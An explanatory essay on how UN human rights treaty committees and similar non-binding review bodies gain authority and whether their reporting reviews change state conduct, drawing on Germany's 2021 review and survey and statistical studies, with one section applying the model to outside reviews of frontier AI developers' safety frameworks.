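# Standing review bodies for frontier AI developers: where their authority comes from and what reporting reviews contribute

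## What is a standing review body, and how does a reporting review work?

A standing review body is a permanent panel that repeatedly reviews the same organisations against a fixed text and publishes its findings. The best-known examples are the committees that monitor the United Nations' human rights treaties. Each committee asks every state that joined its treaty to report on how it is keeping its commitments, questions the state's officials in public, and then publishes what it thinks is wrong. Governments don't have to follow the committee's recommendations and often don't, but sometimes they do, and researchers have studied at length why. The same question arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, if outside panels review them without the power to give them orders.

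A standing review body is permanent, whereas a one-off auditor checks the procedures, delivers a report and doesn't return to ask what became of the recommendations. A regulator does return, but it can also issue orders and fines, while a standing review body can usually only publish. A court binds the parties before it, but it must wait for someone to bring a case. German officials drew the contrast with courts when the UN Human Rights Committee questioned them in October 2021. Committee members had noticed that few people in Germany sent them complaints. According to UN Geneva's *In Dialogue with Germany, Human Rights Committee Commends Solidarity in Receiving Refugees* (2021), the delegation explained that Germany's Constitutional Court settles such complaints, and that applicants find the European Court of Human Rights more appealing because its decisions bind the government directly.

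The boundaries are not always clear. The Human Rights Committee also decides complaints from individuals, which is why Lanzl (2022), in *Bericht über die Tätigkeit des Menschenrechtsausschusses der Vereinten Nationen im Jahre 2021*, describes it as a quasi-judicial organ. Peer review among states is a similar process, but the reviewers are other governments rather than independent experts.

### The treaty committees

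A treaty committee (the UN calls it a "treaty body") is a committee of independent experts that monitors one UN human rights treaty. There are nine core treaties, each with its own committee. The committees have 10 to 25 members, according to the *Simple Guide to the UN Treaty Bodies* (2022), a handbook from the non-governmental International Service for Human Rights (ISHR). The states that joined a treaty nominate and elect the members of its committee, usually directly, for renewable four-year terms, with half the seats up for election every two years. Members serve in a personal capacity and receive a daily allowance for meetings but no salary. It is disputed whether members elected by the states they review are independent enough.

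The discussion below draws on the Human Rights Committee, which is separate from the UN Human Rights Council, a body made up of governments. The Committee's 18 members monitor compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty in force since 1976 that covers, among other things, torture, arbitrary detention, free expression and the right to vote. The Covenant has 173 states parties, and the Committee's rules provide for three sessions a year.

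The Covenant, including the duty to report in article 40, is legally binding on every state that has ratified it. The Committee's concluding observations, the findings and recommendations it publishes after reviewing a state, are not binding. They are worded as advice, and most of the recommendations to Germany begin with "the State party should". The Committee cannot fine a state that ignores them or suspend it from the treaty. One Committee member conceded in an interview with UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, that states ignore very many of its observations and decisions on complaints.

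### One review, from first questions to last letter

In the ordinary procedure, as Lanzl describes it, the state first writes its report, and a task force of three to five Committee members then draws up a list of questions, called the list of issues. For its seventh review, Germany used a simplified procedure in which the Committee sent its list first and Germany's answers counted as the report.

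The German Federal Government's *Seventh periodic report submitted by Germany under article 40 of the Covenant* (2020) was due in 2019 and reached the Committee on 12 March 2020. It opens with an apology for the delay. The government went through the list paragraph by paragraph and did not always accept the premise of a question. For example, it did not share the concern that people whom German companies harm abroad have too little access to justice. It replied that victims can sue those companies in German courts and that plaintiffs who live elsewhere can receive legal aid on the same terms as residents.

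The Committee can check such answers against shadow reports, which outside groups submit and the reviewers read alongside the reviewed party's own report. In September 2021, KOK, a German network of organisations against human trafficking, submitted one that arranged its comments by the numbered paragraphs of the Committee's list. Committee members could therefore compare the government's and KOK's answers to the same question.

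The public dialogue took place on 11 and 12 October 2021, about nineteen months after the report arrived. Officials from five federal ministries took part, some by video from Berlin. The exchange on intersex children, who are born with variations of sex characteristics, shows how such a session works. Germany had legislated on their treatment, but a government-commissioned study still put the number of "masculinising" and "feminising" operations on intersex children up to the age of nine at around 1,900 a year. A Committee member asked how Germany meant to protect these children. The delegation pointed to the new law of May 2021, said that an operation on a child who cannot consent needs judicial review, and promised an evaluation. There were no guidelines for doctors yet, but there was an explanatory film for parents. The Committee then asked whether Germany had discussed abolishing the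 limitation period for claims, because surgeons operate when patients are very young and the period may have run out by the time they could bring a claim.

The German delegation qualified everything it said about the future, because Germany had just held an election and a new government would soon take office. The officials who answer questions in Geneva may not work for the ministers who later decide what to do with the findings.

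The UN Human Rights Committee adopted its *Concluding observations on the seventh periodic report of Germany* (2021) on 1 November, and the UN issued them on 30 November. They begin with a short list of welcome reforms and then cover 23 subjects, stating a concern and making a recommendation on each. Within three weeks of the exchange about limitation periods, the Committee had recommended that Germany ensure victims have access to remedies, including by revising how limitation periods apply to violations in childhood, and that it consider a compensation fund. On companies abroad, where the government had rejected the premise, the Committee repeated its concern and asked Germany to remove the remaining barriers. In seven places it referred back to a recommendation from its previous review of Germany.

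The Committee chose three of its recommendations for follow-up, on intersex people, institutional care and surveillance, and asked for a reply by 5 November 2024. This three-year interval is generous, and Lanzl reports that the Committee had recently lengthened it to reduce the burden on states while keeping the conversation going. Germany replied on time, in November 2024, according to *State Follow-up Reports*, a listing kept by the CCPR Centre, a non-governmental organisation that follows the Committee. The UN library dates the German Federal Government's *Information received from Germany on follow-up to the concluding observations* (2025) to 22 January 2025.

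The Committee grades such replies by letter. An A requires evidence of what the UN Human Rights Committee calls "significant action taken" towards the recommendation, and a B means the response was partially satisfactory. According to training material from ISHR, a C means the response was unsatisfactory, a D means the state did not reply even after reminders, and an E means the state took measures that go against the recommendation.

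UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Adopts Reports on Follow-Up to Concluding Observations* (2025) summarises the July 2025 meeting at which the Committee considered Germany's reply. On intersex children, the Committee welcomed the ongoing review of the law, regretted that Germany had provided too little information on how the law worked in practice, and repeated most of its 2021 recommendations. Members remarked that a country with Germany's resources could have supplied the data. The Committee then closed the follow-up procedure with a letter and told Germany to put any further information in its next report. The Committee will send Germany a list of issues in 2027, and Germany must answer it in that report, which is due in 2028 and may not exceed 21,200 words. The next dialogue will take place in 2029, eight years after the last.

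This is roughly how a review goes when the state cooperates and the Committee can meet. Although the Committee is a permanent body, it held no autumn session in 2025 because of the UN's financial crisis, as its rapporteur explained in UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session, Adopts Annual Report* (2026). UN Geneva (2026) also reported that in March 2026 Yvonne Donders, the member in charge of follow-up, told colleagues that many replies from states were still waiting to be assessed and that a lack of money was causing the delay.

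### What a review of AI developers would examine

Frontier AI developers already produce documents that a panel could review. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted 12 companies that had published one by May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The frameworks mostly deal with catastrophic risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or loss of control over the AI itself. A risk report is the developer's periodic account of the risks its models pose and the safeguards in place. In a reporting review, the risk report would serve the same purpose as Germany's answers did in 2020. Reviewers would send questions, outside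 researchers could file shadow reports, and company staff would take the role of the German delegation. For evidence beyond the paperwork, the panel might rely on an embedded evaluator, which the Human Rights Committee did not have in the German ministries. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with lasting access inside a developer, close to that of an employee.

The harder choice is which text to review against. Homewood and colleagues separate compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. The Human Rights Committee could tell Germany that its new law on intersex children fell short because it was applying a Covenant that Germany had not written alone and cannot amend alone. A developer, however, writes its own framework and can rewrite it.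 A panel that checks only compliance would therefore have no ground for objecting to a weak framework that the company follows fully. To object, it would need an outside text, such as a shared standard or a statute.

### Authority and its look-alikes

Authority here means the capacity to have one's judgement treated as a reason to act, without using force or having to win the argument each time. Other things are easy to mistake for authority because they can look the same from outside. In each case, a panel recommends something and then it happens.

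The German justice ministry could draft a bill to extend the limitation period because of coercion, persuasion or authority. It would be coerced if Germany otherwise had to pay a fine for every month of delay, but the Committee cannot impose such a fine. It would be persuaded if its officials read the Committee's reasoning and concluded that it was right, in which case an unsigned letter with the same reasoning would have worked just as well. It would be responding to authority if the officials drafted the bill because the request came from the Committee, and would do so even if some of them still thought the old rule defensible.

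Mere compliance means that conduct matches a recommendation, whatever the reason. For example, in its follow-up assessment of Germany, the Committee welcomed amendments to the country's surveillance law that moved in the direction it wanted. But the Committee also said that the legislature had made them in response to decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court. The law might well be the same today if the Committee had never met. A count of reforms that match the Committee's advice would still include this one, so a high count is weak evidence of authority.

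Real decisions usually have mixed motives. A minister may half agree with a recommendation, dislike the headlines, and also feel that they should listen to the Committee. The distinction still matters to anyone designing a panel without enforcement powers. Such a panel can try to persuade, but if it has to convince a company's engineers and lawyers afresh on every point, it is in no better position than any other well-informed critic.

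### Three possible sources of authority

The reporting review itself might produce authority. It is a recurring procedure in which the reviewed party reports on itself, answers questions and receives published findings. Somebody inside the organisation has to collect the answers and may learn about problems in doing so. The Committee member who spoke to UN Today thought that this self-examination can prompt improvements even before the dialogue. Repetition could add to the effect, because officials who know that the same panel will return with the same questions have a reason to keep track of its recommendations. In 2021 the Committee asked Germany which department had that job. Over several rounds, answering to the panel might become a normal part of the work. It might equally become a routine that officials complete and forget, and the seven recommendations that the Committee had to raise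 again in 2021 are at least as consistent with that outcome.

Soft-law pronouncements, which are published but non-binding statements of what a rule requires, are a second candidate. When a treaty committee issues one about its treaty for all the states that joined, it is called a general comment. The Human Rights Committee had adopted 37 by early 2022. A general comment could carry weight because it exists before a dispute comes up. When the Committee advised Germany on climate protection, preventive detention and defamation, it cited a general comment each time, so Germany could hardly complain that the rule had been invented for its case. Courts and campaigners can also use general comments without waiting for a review. A government may still object that the committee has read into the treaty something the states never agreed to.

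A body can also have custodial standing, which comes from being appointed to watch over a founding text by the text itself or by those who adopted it. The Human Rights Committee is the plainest example, since article 28 of the Covenant establishes it. On this view, a state that accepted the Covenant also accepted the Committee, and owes it a hearing whether or not a particular finding is well argued. Not every committee has such an article. The UN's Economic and Social Council created the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights by resolution in 1985, so it is technically not a treaty body, as the United Nations (2012) notes in a fact sheet. Yet apart from that origin and the way its members are elected, ISHR sees no major difference between its role and that of the other committees. An AI developer could give a panel custodial standing by naming it in the company's safety framework,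 but the next revision could remove the panel unless something outside the company protected the appointment.

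## How have researchers measured the authority of treaty committees?

Researchers have asked participants what they believe about the reviews, because a government's conduct alone doesn't show whether it respects a committee. Valentina Carraro did this for the treaty committees, and Hortense Jongen did it for three reviews of how states fight corruption. Both worked at Maastricht University on the same research grant and asked many of the same questions, so their results are easy to compare but don't come from two independent teams.

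### Authority as a belief

Jongen (2018), in *The authority of peer reviews among states in the global governance of corruption*, treats authority as a relation between a reviewer and its audience. An institution has authority when its audience believes its power is legitimate and therefore thinks it right to defer to the institution. Authority in this sense exists only as far as people recognise it, so the same review can have a lot of authority for one official and very little for another.

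A more traditional approach measures delegated authority, the decision-making powers that states formally give an organisation. But reviews that can only make recommendations have almost no such powers, so they would all score close to zero. The measure therefore couldn't explain why officials take some reviews more seriously than others.

Researchers can also count how often courts cite a committee, or how many of its recommendations governments carry out. But judges may cite a general comment only to reject it or to support a result they had already reached, and a ministry may follow one for years without citing it. Reforms are no easier to interpret, as Germany's surveillance law showed. Asking people about their beliefs comes closer to explaining why they acted, though an official can sincerely respect a committee and still do nothing.

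Jongen divides the belief into three parts. Mission covers whether officials think the review has an appropriate purpose, host organisation and set of standards. Proceduralism covers whether they think the review is free of political bias and applies its rules evenly. Capabilities covers whether they think it delivers useful results, such as pressure on laggards or an accurate picture of each country.

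Carraro (2019), in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, measured something close to the treaty committees' capabilities alone. She calls it process-based performance, meaning how well an organisation achieves the smaller results that might lead to its final goal. The four results she chose were pressure, learning, an accurate overview of each state's performance, and recommendations that a state can feasibly carry out. High marks on these give officials reason to defer to a committee, but they don't directly show that anyone defers.

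### The committees and the Universal Periodic Review

Carraro compared the committees' reporting reviews with the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), a peer review among states that every UN member goes through. The UN General Assembly called for it in the 2006 resolution that created the Human Rights Council. At the time of Carraro's study, each state underwent review every four years. The procedure is much like a committee's, but the reviewing governments assess the state against all the human rights obligations it has taken on rather than a single treaty. Each UPR recommendation carries the name of the country that made it, whereas a committee adopts its recommendations by consensus.

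She interviewed 40 people and ran an online survey. Her UPR respondents were diplomats, who review other states and also answer for their own. For the committees, she asked both committee members and diplomats from the reviewed states. Each survey question asked to what extent the respondent believed the review "successfully" achieved one of the results. The answers were "not at all", "to some extent", "to a large extent", "completely" and "I do not know". The table gives the share who answered "to a large extent" or "completely".

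| Result | Universal Periodic Review | Treaty committees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peer pressure | A majority | Not asked, because the reviewers are not states |
| Public pressure | A slightly smaller majority | Over a third |
| Learning | Over 40 per cent | A majority, with opinion strongly divided |
| Accurate overview | Half | A substantial majority |
| Feasible recommendations | A majority | A clear majority |

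The UPR did clearly better on pressure and the committees clearly better on accuracy. The difference on learning is less certain, partly because Carraro asked about mutual learning for the UPR but about learning of any kind for the committees. Still, no interviewee named learning as an achievement of the UPR, while several credited the committees with it, often in an indirect form. One said the committees had changed how people talk about disability, so that "persons with a disability" replaced older terms.

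One interviewee proposed testing accuracy by removing the country names from the UPR reports on Finland and China and asking readers which country respects human rights more. The interviewee expected readers to get it wrong from the UPR reports but right from the committees' concluding observations. Nobody seems to have run this test, but *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review* (2019) found that states with worse records on civil and political rights generally receive more recommendations, even after controlling for other factors. A similar pattern holds for women's rights. The interviewee could still be right about the reports' content, because counting recommendations treats mild and severe ones alike. But insiders may be underrating how well the UPR identifies the worst performers.

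Interviewees found the committees' recommendations specific but often unrealistic, and those of the UPR realistic but vague, a difference that the scores for feasible recommendations do not show. Carraro checked whether UPR recommendations were vague using a database from UPR Info, a non-governmental organisation in Geneva. Only 34 per cent of the 46,584 recommendations that states had made in the UPR by May 2016 asked for a specific action.

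### Why participants think governments comply

Carraro then asked her interviewees whether these results lead governments to comply and compared their answers with three models of why states keep international commitments.

Under the enforcement model, governments comply when they expect a breach to do them more harm than good, for example through lost aid or a damaged reputation, so a review helps by creating pressure. Under the management model, governments mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign, but fail because the rules are unclear or they lack money and skilled staff. A review then helps by showing them what is wrong and how to fix it. Under the constructivist model, governments come to see compliance as the right thing to do through persuasion and repeated contact with people who already think so. The most important factors are then learning and whether governments regard the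 rules as legitimate.

The interviews gave some support to all three, and the most to enforcement. Interviewees thought that the committees help governments that already want to improve. For example, Angola adopted a law against violence against women shortly after the Human Rights Committee recommended one, and one interviewee said that several people in the country had confirmed the connection. Interviewees said that the committees could do little when a government was unwilling, but that the UPR could still push it. One explained that UPR recommendations are hard to reject because each comes from a named country, and that an expert's might be easier to reject. Another said that governments with little interest in human rights treat a committee review as an academic exercise and forget it when they leave the room.

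Carraro's test could hardly have ruled out any of the three models, because she uses them as aids to interpretation and accepts that all three may operate at once. She relied on interviews alone for this step because she thought compliance too complex for survey questions, but the interviewees couldn't know what a government would have done without the review. Their answers do show what participants think gets a reluctant government to comply, which is mostly pressure. However, a minister who accepts a recommendation for fear of losing a trade deal is responding to something closer to coercion than to authority.

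### A reporting review without an expert keeper of the text

The Universal Periodic Review (UPR) is useful for working out where authority comes from because it reviews states' reports but has no panel of independent experts overseeing a particular treaty, and its reviewers publish nothing like general comments. If repeated reporting and questioning were enough to create authority, the UPR should have it.

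Interviewees said that the regular review cycle does add pressure, because officials want to show that they have already acted on the last round of recommendations. One pointed to North Korea, which accepted no recommendations in its first review and more than a hundred in its second, though accepting a recommendation is much easier than carrying it out. But *A double-edged sword*, a doctoral thesis (Carraro, 2017), found that participants often see the UPR as unfair to certain groups of states. It also concluded that the committees' recommendations carry little political weight, so the committees' expertise did not make up for their lack of government backing.

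The committees' advantage in accuracy may have causes other than their appointment as keepers of a treaty, because the committees and the UPR also differ in who does the reviewing, whose name is on a recommendation, and how easily campaigners can find out what a state has promised. Carraro attributes the committees' high marks mainly to their members' expertise. A panel for AI developers could recruit such experts without a treaty, but it would lack the diplomatic pressure of the UPR unless governments backed its recommendations.

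The two reviews also affect each other. For *When Recommendations Collide*, Carraro interviewed 22 diplomats, committee experts, and UN and NGO staff about what happens when the reviews overlap. Governments often consult committee reports when they write their UPR recommendations, which can turn expert advice into a political commitment. But the UPR, unlike the committees, requires a state to declare whether it supports a recommendation or merely "notes" it. A state can therefore publicly avoid committing to a committee's advice by noting the UPR version. It can also follow the UPR's softer wording and treat that as enough. Such overlaps are common at least on torture, where Carraro, in *The more the better?*, found frequent duplication in the recommendations that 14 countries received between 2012 and 2016.

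Contradictions are rarer but do more damage. In 2014 the Committee against Torture told Sweden that it should always be able to prosecute torture, no matter how long ago it took place. A few years later the Human Rights Committee recommended a time limit proportionate to the gravity of the crime. Interviewees partly excused contradictions between the UPR and the committees because they expected governments to disagree. They were less forgiving when the committees contradicted one another, because they expected experts to be consistent. A body whose authority depends on expertise can therefore lose that authority by giving inconsistent advice, even where a political body would not.

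### Three anti-corruption reviews

Jongen studied three systems of peer review among states, not expert committees, but she measured all three parts of authority and had enough responses to compare average scores. The OECD Working Group on Bribery reviewed how 43 states, including all OECD members, were combating the bribery of foreign officials. The Group of States against Corruption (GRECO) covered the 47 members of the Council of Europe as well as Belarus and the United States. The Implementation Review Mechanism of the UN Convention against Corruption covered 183 states. In the second half of 2015, Jongen sampled 558 officials, made up of national experts, diplomats and staff of the three organisations. She received 272 responses and also drew on 45 interviews. The table shows some of the officials' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher is more favourable.

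| Belief about the review | GRECO | OECD Working Group | UN mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer review is an appropriate tool | 3.34 | 3.46 | 3.35 |
| It is free of political bias | 2.97 | 2.44 | 2.60 |
| It exerts peer pressure | 2.69 | 2.92 | 2.30 |
| It exerts public pressure | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.10 |
| It gives an accurate overview | 3.07 | 2.96 | 2.68 |
| It brings about learning | 2.97 | 2.94 | 2.91 |
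| It gives feasible recommendations | 3.01 | 2.78 | 2.82 |
| It identifies needs for technical assistance | 2.34 | 2.44 | 2.85 |

Jongen concludes that GRECO has the most authority of the three, but the ranking depends on how one weighs the different beliefs. A reader who cares most about peer pressure would put the OECD group first. Transparency International, an anti-corruption NGO, has called the OECD group "the gold standard in monitoring". The differences between the reviews are moderate. Which review an official was rating accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in the answers on peer pressure and about 5 per cent on accuracy.

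Jongen considered three explanations. The first was membership. She expected officials in smaller and more homogeneous groups to trust one another more, and this trust to strengthen the review's authority. But officials in the much larger UN mechanism trusted their fellow delegates as much (2.93) as those in GRECO (2.92) and the OECD group (2.84).

The membership did matter, though, because delegates wanted different things from a review. Many Western European delegates knew GRECO or the OECD group and found the UN mechanism weak by comparison. Several delegates from Africa and Asia thought a review should help states without intruding on them, and they saw the UN mechanism's restraint as an advantage. African delegates gave its recommendations 3.31 for feasibility, while Western Europeans gave them 2.48. This gap is wider than any gap between the three reviews in the table. A single average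 for the UN mechanism would describe neither group, which is a good reason to treat authority as a relation between a review and its audience.

Institutional design was the second explanation. In GRECO and the OECD group, all members discuss each country's report in a plenary meeting, and the reviewed state has no vote when they adopt it. Both groups then check whether the state has acted on the recommendations. In the UN mechanism, the reviewers had to agree on the report with the reviewed state, which could also decline a country visit. The members did not discuss individual reports together, and the mechanism had no system of follow-up. Delegates therefore knew too little about one another's performance to apply pressure. Some suspected that states could water down their own reports. Jongen points out that this suspicion reduces the mechanism's authority whether or not it is true.

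Even when the reviewed state has no vote, other delegates can have a conflict of interest. A recommendation to one country becomes a standard for the next, so delegates have a reason to resist any recommendation that their own government would find inconvenient. GRECO and the OECD group have similar rules, yet officials saw far more political bias in the OECD group. Some interviewees blamed the influence of the United States, which can send large delegations and prepare in detail. Several also said American involvement was one reason the group could press laggards so hard.

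Jongen's third explanation was the type of official who takes part. Subject specialists such as prosecutors and judges carry out the evaluations in all three reviews, but more career diplomats attend the plenary meetings of the UN mechanism than those of the other two. Interviewees said that the diplomats turn the discussion towards procedure, often know too little about corruption to ask critical questions, and don't report what they learn to the ministries at home.

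These explanations are plausible, but three cases are too few to separate their effects. The UN mechanism had by far the most members, the least demanding procedure and the most diplomats. Its low scores for pressure could come from any or all of these.

### When officials feel the pressure but governments don't act

Jongen later examined the OECD group on its own, using 74 survey responses and 17 interviews. The survey also dates from 2015, so the responses probably overlap with those in her earlier study and should not count as a second confirmation. About 76 per cent of respondents thought that the group exerts peer pressure to a large extent or completely, and 51 per cent thought the same of public pressure. Ninety per cent of the delegates surveyed agreed that they themselves felt under pressure to act on the group's recommendations.

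Nearly all the delegates felt the pressure, but according to the OECD, 21 of the 44 states that had joined its convention against foreign bribery by then had never concluded a case. Transparency International found that the number of states actively enforcing the convention fell from seven to four between 2018 and 2020.

The delegates' explanation was that pressure falls on whoever has to attend the next meeting in Paris, while colleagues in other ministries may hardly notice it. Delegates dreaded a repeat evaluation, which the group can demand when a state has made too little progress and which takes up the time of officials across several departments. The threat alone sometimes led to at least minimal reforms. Larger changes tended to follow a scandal, as when Germany stepped up enforcement after the corruption affair at the electronics company Siemens. The reviews were still useful then,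 because they had already identified the gaps in the law and given reformers something to cite.

Carraro and Jongen (2018), in *Leaving the Doors Open or Keeping them Closed?*, used a survey and 43 interviews to study how transparency affects authority in the UPR and the UN anti-corruption mechanism. They found that transparency increased the perceived pressure on states but harmed mutual learning, and that it did not seem to ensure equal treatment.

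The OECD group tries to get both benefits by having delegates discuss the reports in private, so that they can speak frankly, and publishing the reports afterwards. But privacy can't be essential to learning, since the treaty committees question governments in public and their participants still reported a fair amount of learning.

### How far to trust the participants

Carraro gives several reasons for asking participants instead of measuring effects. Some results, such as learning, have no external measure. One review's effect is also very hard to separate from the work of other organisations that demand the same reforms. And because nobody can enforce the recommendations, she argues, a review can work only if the people involved believe in it. But this makes belief necessary at most, and the OECD group's experience suggests that it isn't sufficient. Statistical studies of rights outcomes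 avoid the problem by measuring conduct, although researchers then have to work out what caused it.

Participants may also have reasons to flatter the process. In Carraro's separate figures for committee members and diplomats, about 77 per cent of the members thought that their committees provide feasible recommendations to a large extent or completely, compared with 53 per cent of the diplomats who receive them. A narrow majority also said this of the UPR, but all of those respondents were diplomats. The committees may therefore have had little or no advantage among diplomats, and much of their lead in the combined figures could come from members rating their own work. If the answers on accuracy divided similarly, the committees' lead there would be smaller than it looks.

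The groups in this breakdown may also be small, since the percentages would fit as few as 43 committee members and 30 diplomats. With 30 diplomats, one different answer would change the result by more than three percentage points. The survey combined answers about different committees, so it can't show whether officials respect the Human Rights Committee more than, say, the Committee against Torture.

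Carraro acknowledges that people outside the process might judge it differently. Officials at home, who have to find the money for a reform or draft the law, could be more sceptical than the diplomats in Geneva, or more impressed because they don't see the procedure's weaknesses up close. Their beliefs probably matter more for predicting what a government will do. The OECD respondents were closer to these decisions, because many shared responsibility for enforcing the law at home, but even they had trouble getting other ministries to act.

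The researchers asked whether reviews are appropriate, fair, accurate and effective. Someone could answer yes to all of these and still insist on being convinced of each recommendation before acting on it. Neither researcher reports asking the most direct question about authority, which is whether an official has ever followed a recommendation because of who made it, despite thinking it was mistaken.

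None of these studies compares the functions of a single committee as sources of its authority. Carraro's study covered only the reporting reviews and left out general comments, decisions on individual complaints and inquiries into severe violations. But her respondents knew that the committees do all of these things. A diplomat who said that a committee gives an accurate overview may have been thinking of its last review, or may have trusted the review because of the committee's general comments or its place in the treaty. To find out which, researchers would have to ask the same officials about each function of the same committee separately.

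## Do reporting reviews change what states do?

The surveys measure what participants believe about a review, so they do not show whether police in their own countries stop beating suspects. Many commentators have assumed that reviews do little to change such conduct.

Skeptics point out that the committees can't punish a government that ignores them, and that the government writes the main report on its own conduct. A state with something to hide can leave it out, or send no report at all. Even rich democracies, which have the staff to answer every question, don't always do what the experts recommend. The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton summed up the common view in 2013, writing that "the reports often don't seem to lead to results that matter". *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) quotes her remark as an informal consensus that had not been tested.

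In *The Proof is in the Process* (2020), Creamer and Simmons cite Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) as part of the research arguing that human rights treaties have done little to improve rights in practice because enforcement is weak. Later studies of ratification have found mixed effects, which often depend on how democratic or wealthy a country is.

But a state counts as having ratified a treaty whether it has since been through six reviews or none. A treaty could therefore have little effect on its average member while its reviews still helped the states that took part in them. To find out whether reviews help, researchers have to compare states that have all joined the same treaty.

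### The study of the torture convention

Creamer and Simmons studied reporting under the Convention against Torture, which requires states to submit a first report within a year of joining and another at least every four years. Their data cover 1988 to 2014 and include 154 member states, 53 of which had completed three or more reviews.

Torture is hard to count because it happens in secret. Creamer and Simmons measured outcomes with the Latent Human Rights Protection Scores, which the political scientist Christopher Fariss had estimated for each country and year. Zero is the average over all countries and years, and one unit is one standard deviation. Fariss adjusted for changes in how strictly observers judge governments, since otherwise a country could appear to get worse because monitors had become better at finding abuse. The scores also cover killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention,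 so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean less torture.

An ordinary regression could misestimate the effect of reviews because reviews and reforms affect each other over time. For example, a review might lead a government to set up a national human rights institution, an official body that monitors rights at home, which then helps to prepare the next report. If researchers control for the institution, they remove part of the first review's effect, but if they leave it out, they may credit the second review with improvements the institution made.

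Creamer and Simmons therefore used a marginal structural model. They first estimated how likely each state was to undergo a review in each year, based on factors including its wealth, population, political system, past rights record, treaty memberships and earlier reviews. They then compared the scores of states with different review histories, giving more weight to states whose histories were unlikely according to those estimates.

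For example, suppose two states were reviewed in a given year, one with an 80 per cent chance of being reviewed and the other with a 20 per cent chance. In the simplest version of the method, the first state counts 1.25 times (1 divided by 0.8) and the second counts five times (1 divided by 0.2). After this weighting, reviewed and unreviewed states should be similar on every factor used to estimate those chances. Creamer and Simmons used a variant that makes the weights less extreme.

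They measured the outcome two years after a review, because laws and police practices rarely change immediately. The table shows their two main estimates beside two real changes they offer for comparison.

| Comparison | Difference in Protection Score |
| --- | --- |
| A review in a given year, compared with no review | 0.150 |
| One additional review in a state's history | 0.235 |
| Argentina from 2004 to 2005, while a new president purged the police and military leadership | 0.267 |
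| Ukraine from 2004 to 2005, after the Orange Revolution | 0.185 |

If two states are alike in everything the model includes, except that one has been through two reviews and the other three, the state with three would score 0.235 higher on average. If the state with two reviews scored 0.437, as Argentina did in 2004, the other would score about 0.672 on average. Argentina reached 0.704 in 2005, after the purge, so an extra review goes with an improvement nearly as large as Argentina's that year. That is a lot for a procedure that ends in a list of recommendations, though Creamer and Simmons call the effect modest.

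The 0.235 figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether a fifth review helps as much as a second. If every review added the same amount, three more would add about 0.7 over roughly twelve years.

Creamer and Simmons conclude that repetition matters, because the effect of a single review was barely distinguishable from zero and disappeared in some versions of the model. Their conclusion is plausible but less secure than it may sound. The two estimates, 0.150 and 0.235, aren't far apart, and the fact that only one is clearly above zero doesn't show that they differ from each other.

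### Were the governments already reforming?

A state's past rights record doesn't predict whether it reports to the Committee against Torture. States that had never reported by 2014 started with better scores than those that had reported at least once, but the reporting states later overtook them. These findings rule out the simplest form of the objection that governments which take part in reviews may be the ones that want to improve anyway.

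Governments may also report when they are about to reform, and this is harder to rule out. A government with a bad record and a serious plan to change it would also take part in reviews and then improve. Creamer and Simmons had found earlier that new democracies are less likely to report than other states, but write unusually good reports when they do. They suggest that these governments wait until they are ready for the political consequences. If so, reviews would tend to take place when reforms are already under way.

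The study deals with part of this problem by controlling for recent moves towards democracy, the number of human rights treaties a state has ratified, and whether it lets individuals complain to the Committee. These are signs of commitment, but none measures a government's will to reform, which Creamer and Simmons accept they can't observe. The listed controls also leave out how long a state has belonged to the convention. A state that joined in 1988 has had time for many more reviews than one that joined in 2010, so some of the apparent effect of reviews could come from long membership.

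Reviewed states might have scored higher even without review, by an amount that the controls miss. Creamer and Simmons also calculated how large this hidden advantage would have to be to overturn their result. The effect of an additional review stays significant at the 5 per cent level until the advantage reaches 0.1, and at the looser 10 per cent level it is still significant at 0.16. They describe 0.1 as a bit less than a third of the effect, though it is about 43 per cent of 0.235.

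They infer that hidden factors are unlikely to change the finding much. However, Ukraine's score rose by 0.185 in one year after a change of government, and the result would be in doubt if reviews tended to coincide with political changes about half that large. This would have to be true on average across all the states in the data, even after controlling for democratisation.

Better evidence would come from reviews that took place early or late for reasons unrelated to a government's plans, such as a backlog in Geneva. The loss of the Human Rights Committee's autumn 2025 session might eventually allow a small test of this kind, if it delayed some states' reviews but not others'.

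### The same question for women's rights

*The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights* (Creamer and Simmons, 2018) had already found that reviews under the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women had a significant positive cumulative effect on women's rights. The torture result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one treaty or one set of scores. But the same two researchers carried out both studies, and reforming governments might also be more willing to take part in reviews of women's rights.

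*Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania Law School, describes a study of all 621 reports that states submitted under the women's convention from 1982 to 2014. Richer and larger countries were more likely to report in a given year. The summary's account of Mexico is a reason for caution about what reviews achieve. Mexican legislators referred to the convention and the committee's recommendations more often than legislators elsewhere in the region, but discrimination and violence against women persisted for the first twenty years after Mexico ratified the convention.

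### Four ways a review could change conduct

Even a sound estimate wouldn't explain how a meeting in Geneva leads to better treatment in a police cell. In their 2020 article, Creamer and Simmons set out four possible mechanisms and checked whether the conditions for each exist under four treaties: the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the conventions on torture, women's rights and children's rights. They didn't test whether any of the mechanisms produces the improvements.

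Elite socialisation means that officials who deal with a committee gradually adopt its standards, partly because they find its arguments convincing and partly because they want its approval. Of the four mechanisms, this one comes closest to authority. Research suggests that persuasion works best when the speaker is expert, clear and respectful, so Creamer and Simmons examined how committee members spoke to delegations from five Latin American countries. During the Cold War, members were often deferential. They became more direct from the late 1980s, and some were confrontational around 2000. By the 2010s the tone had become more technical. For example, one member suggested that Mexico use video recordings and GPS equipment to stop officials from falsifying detention registers.

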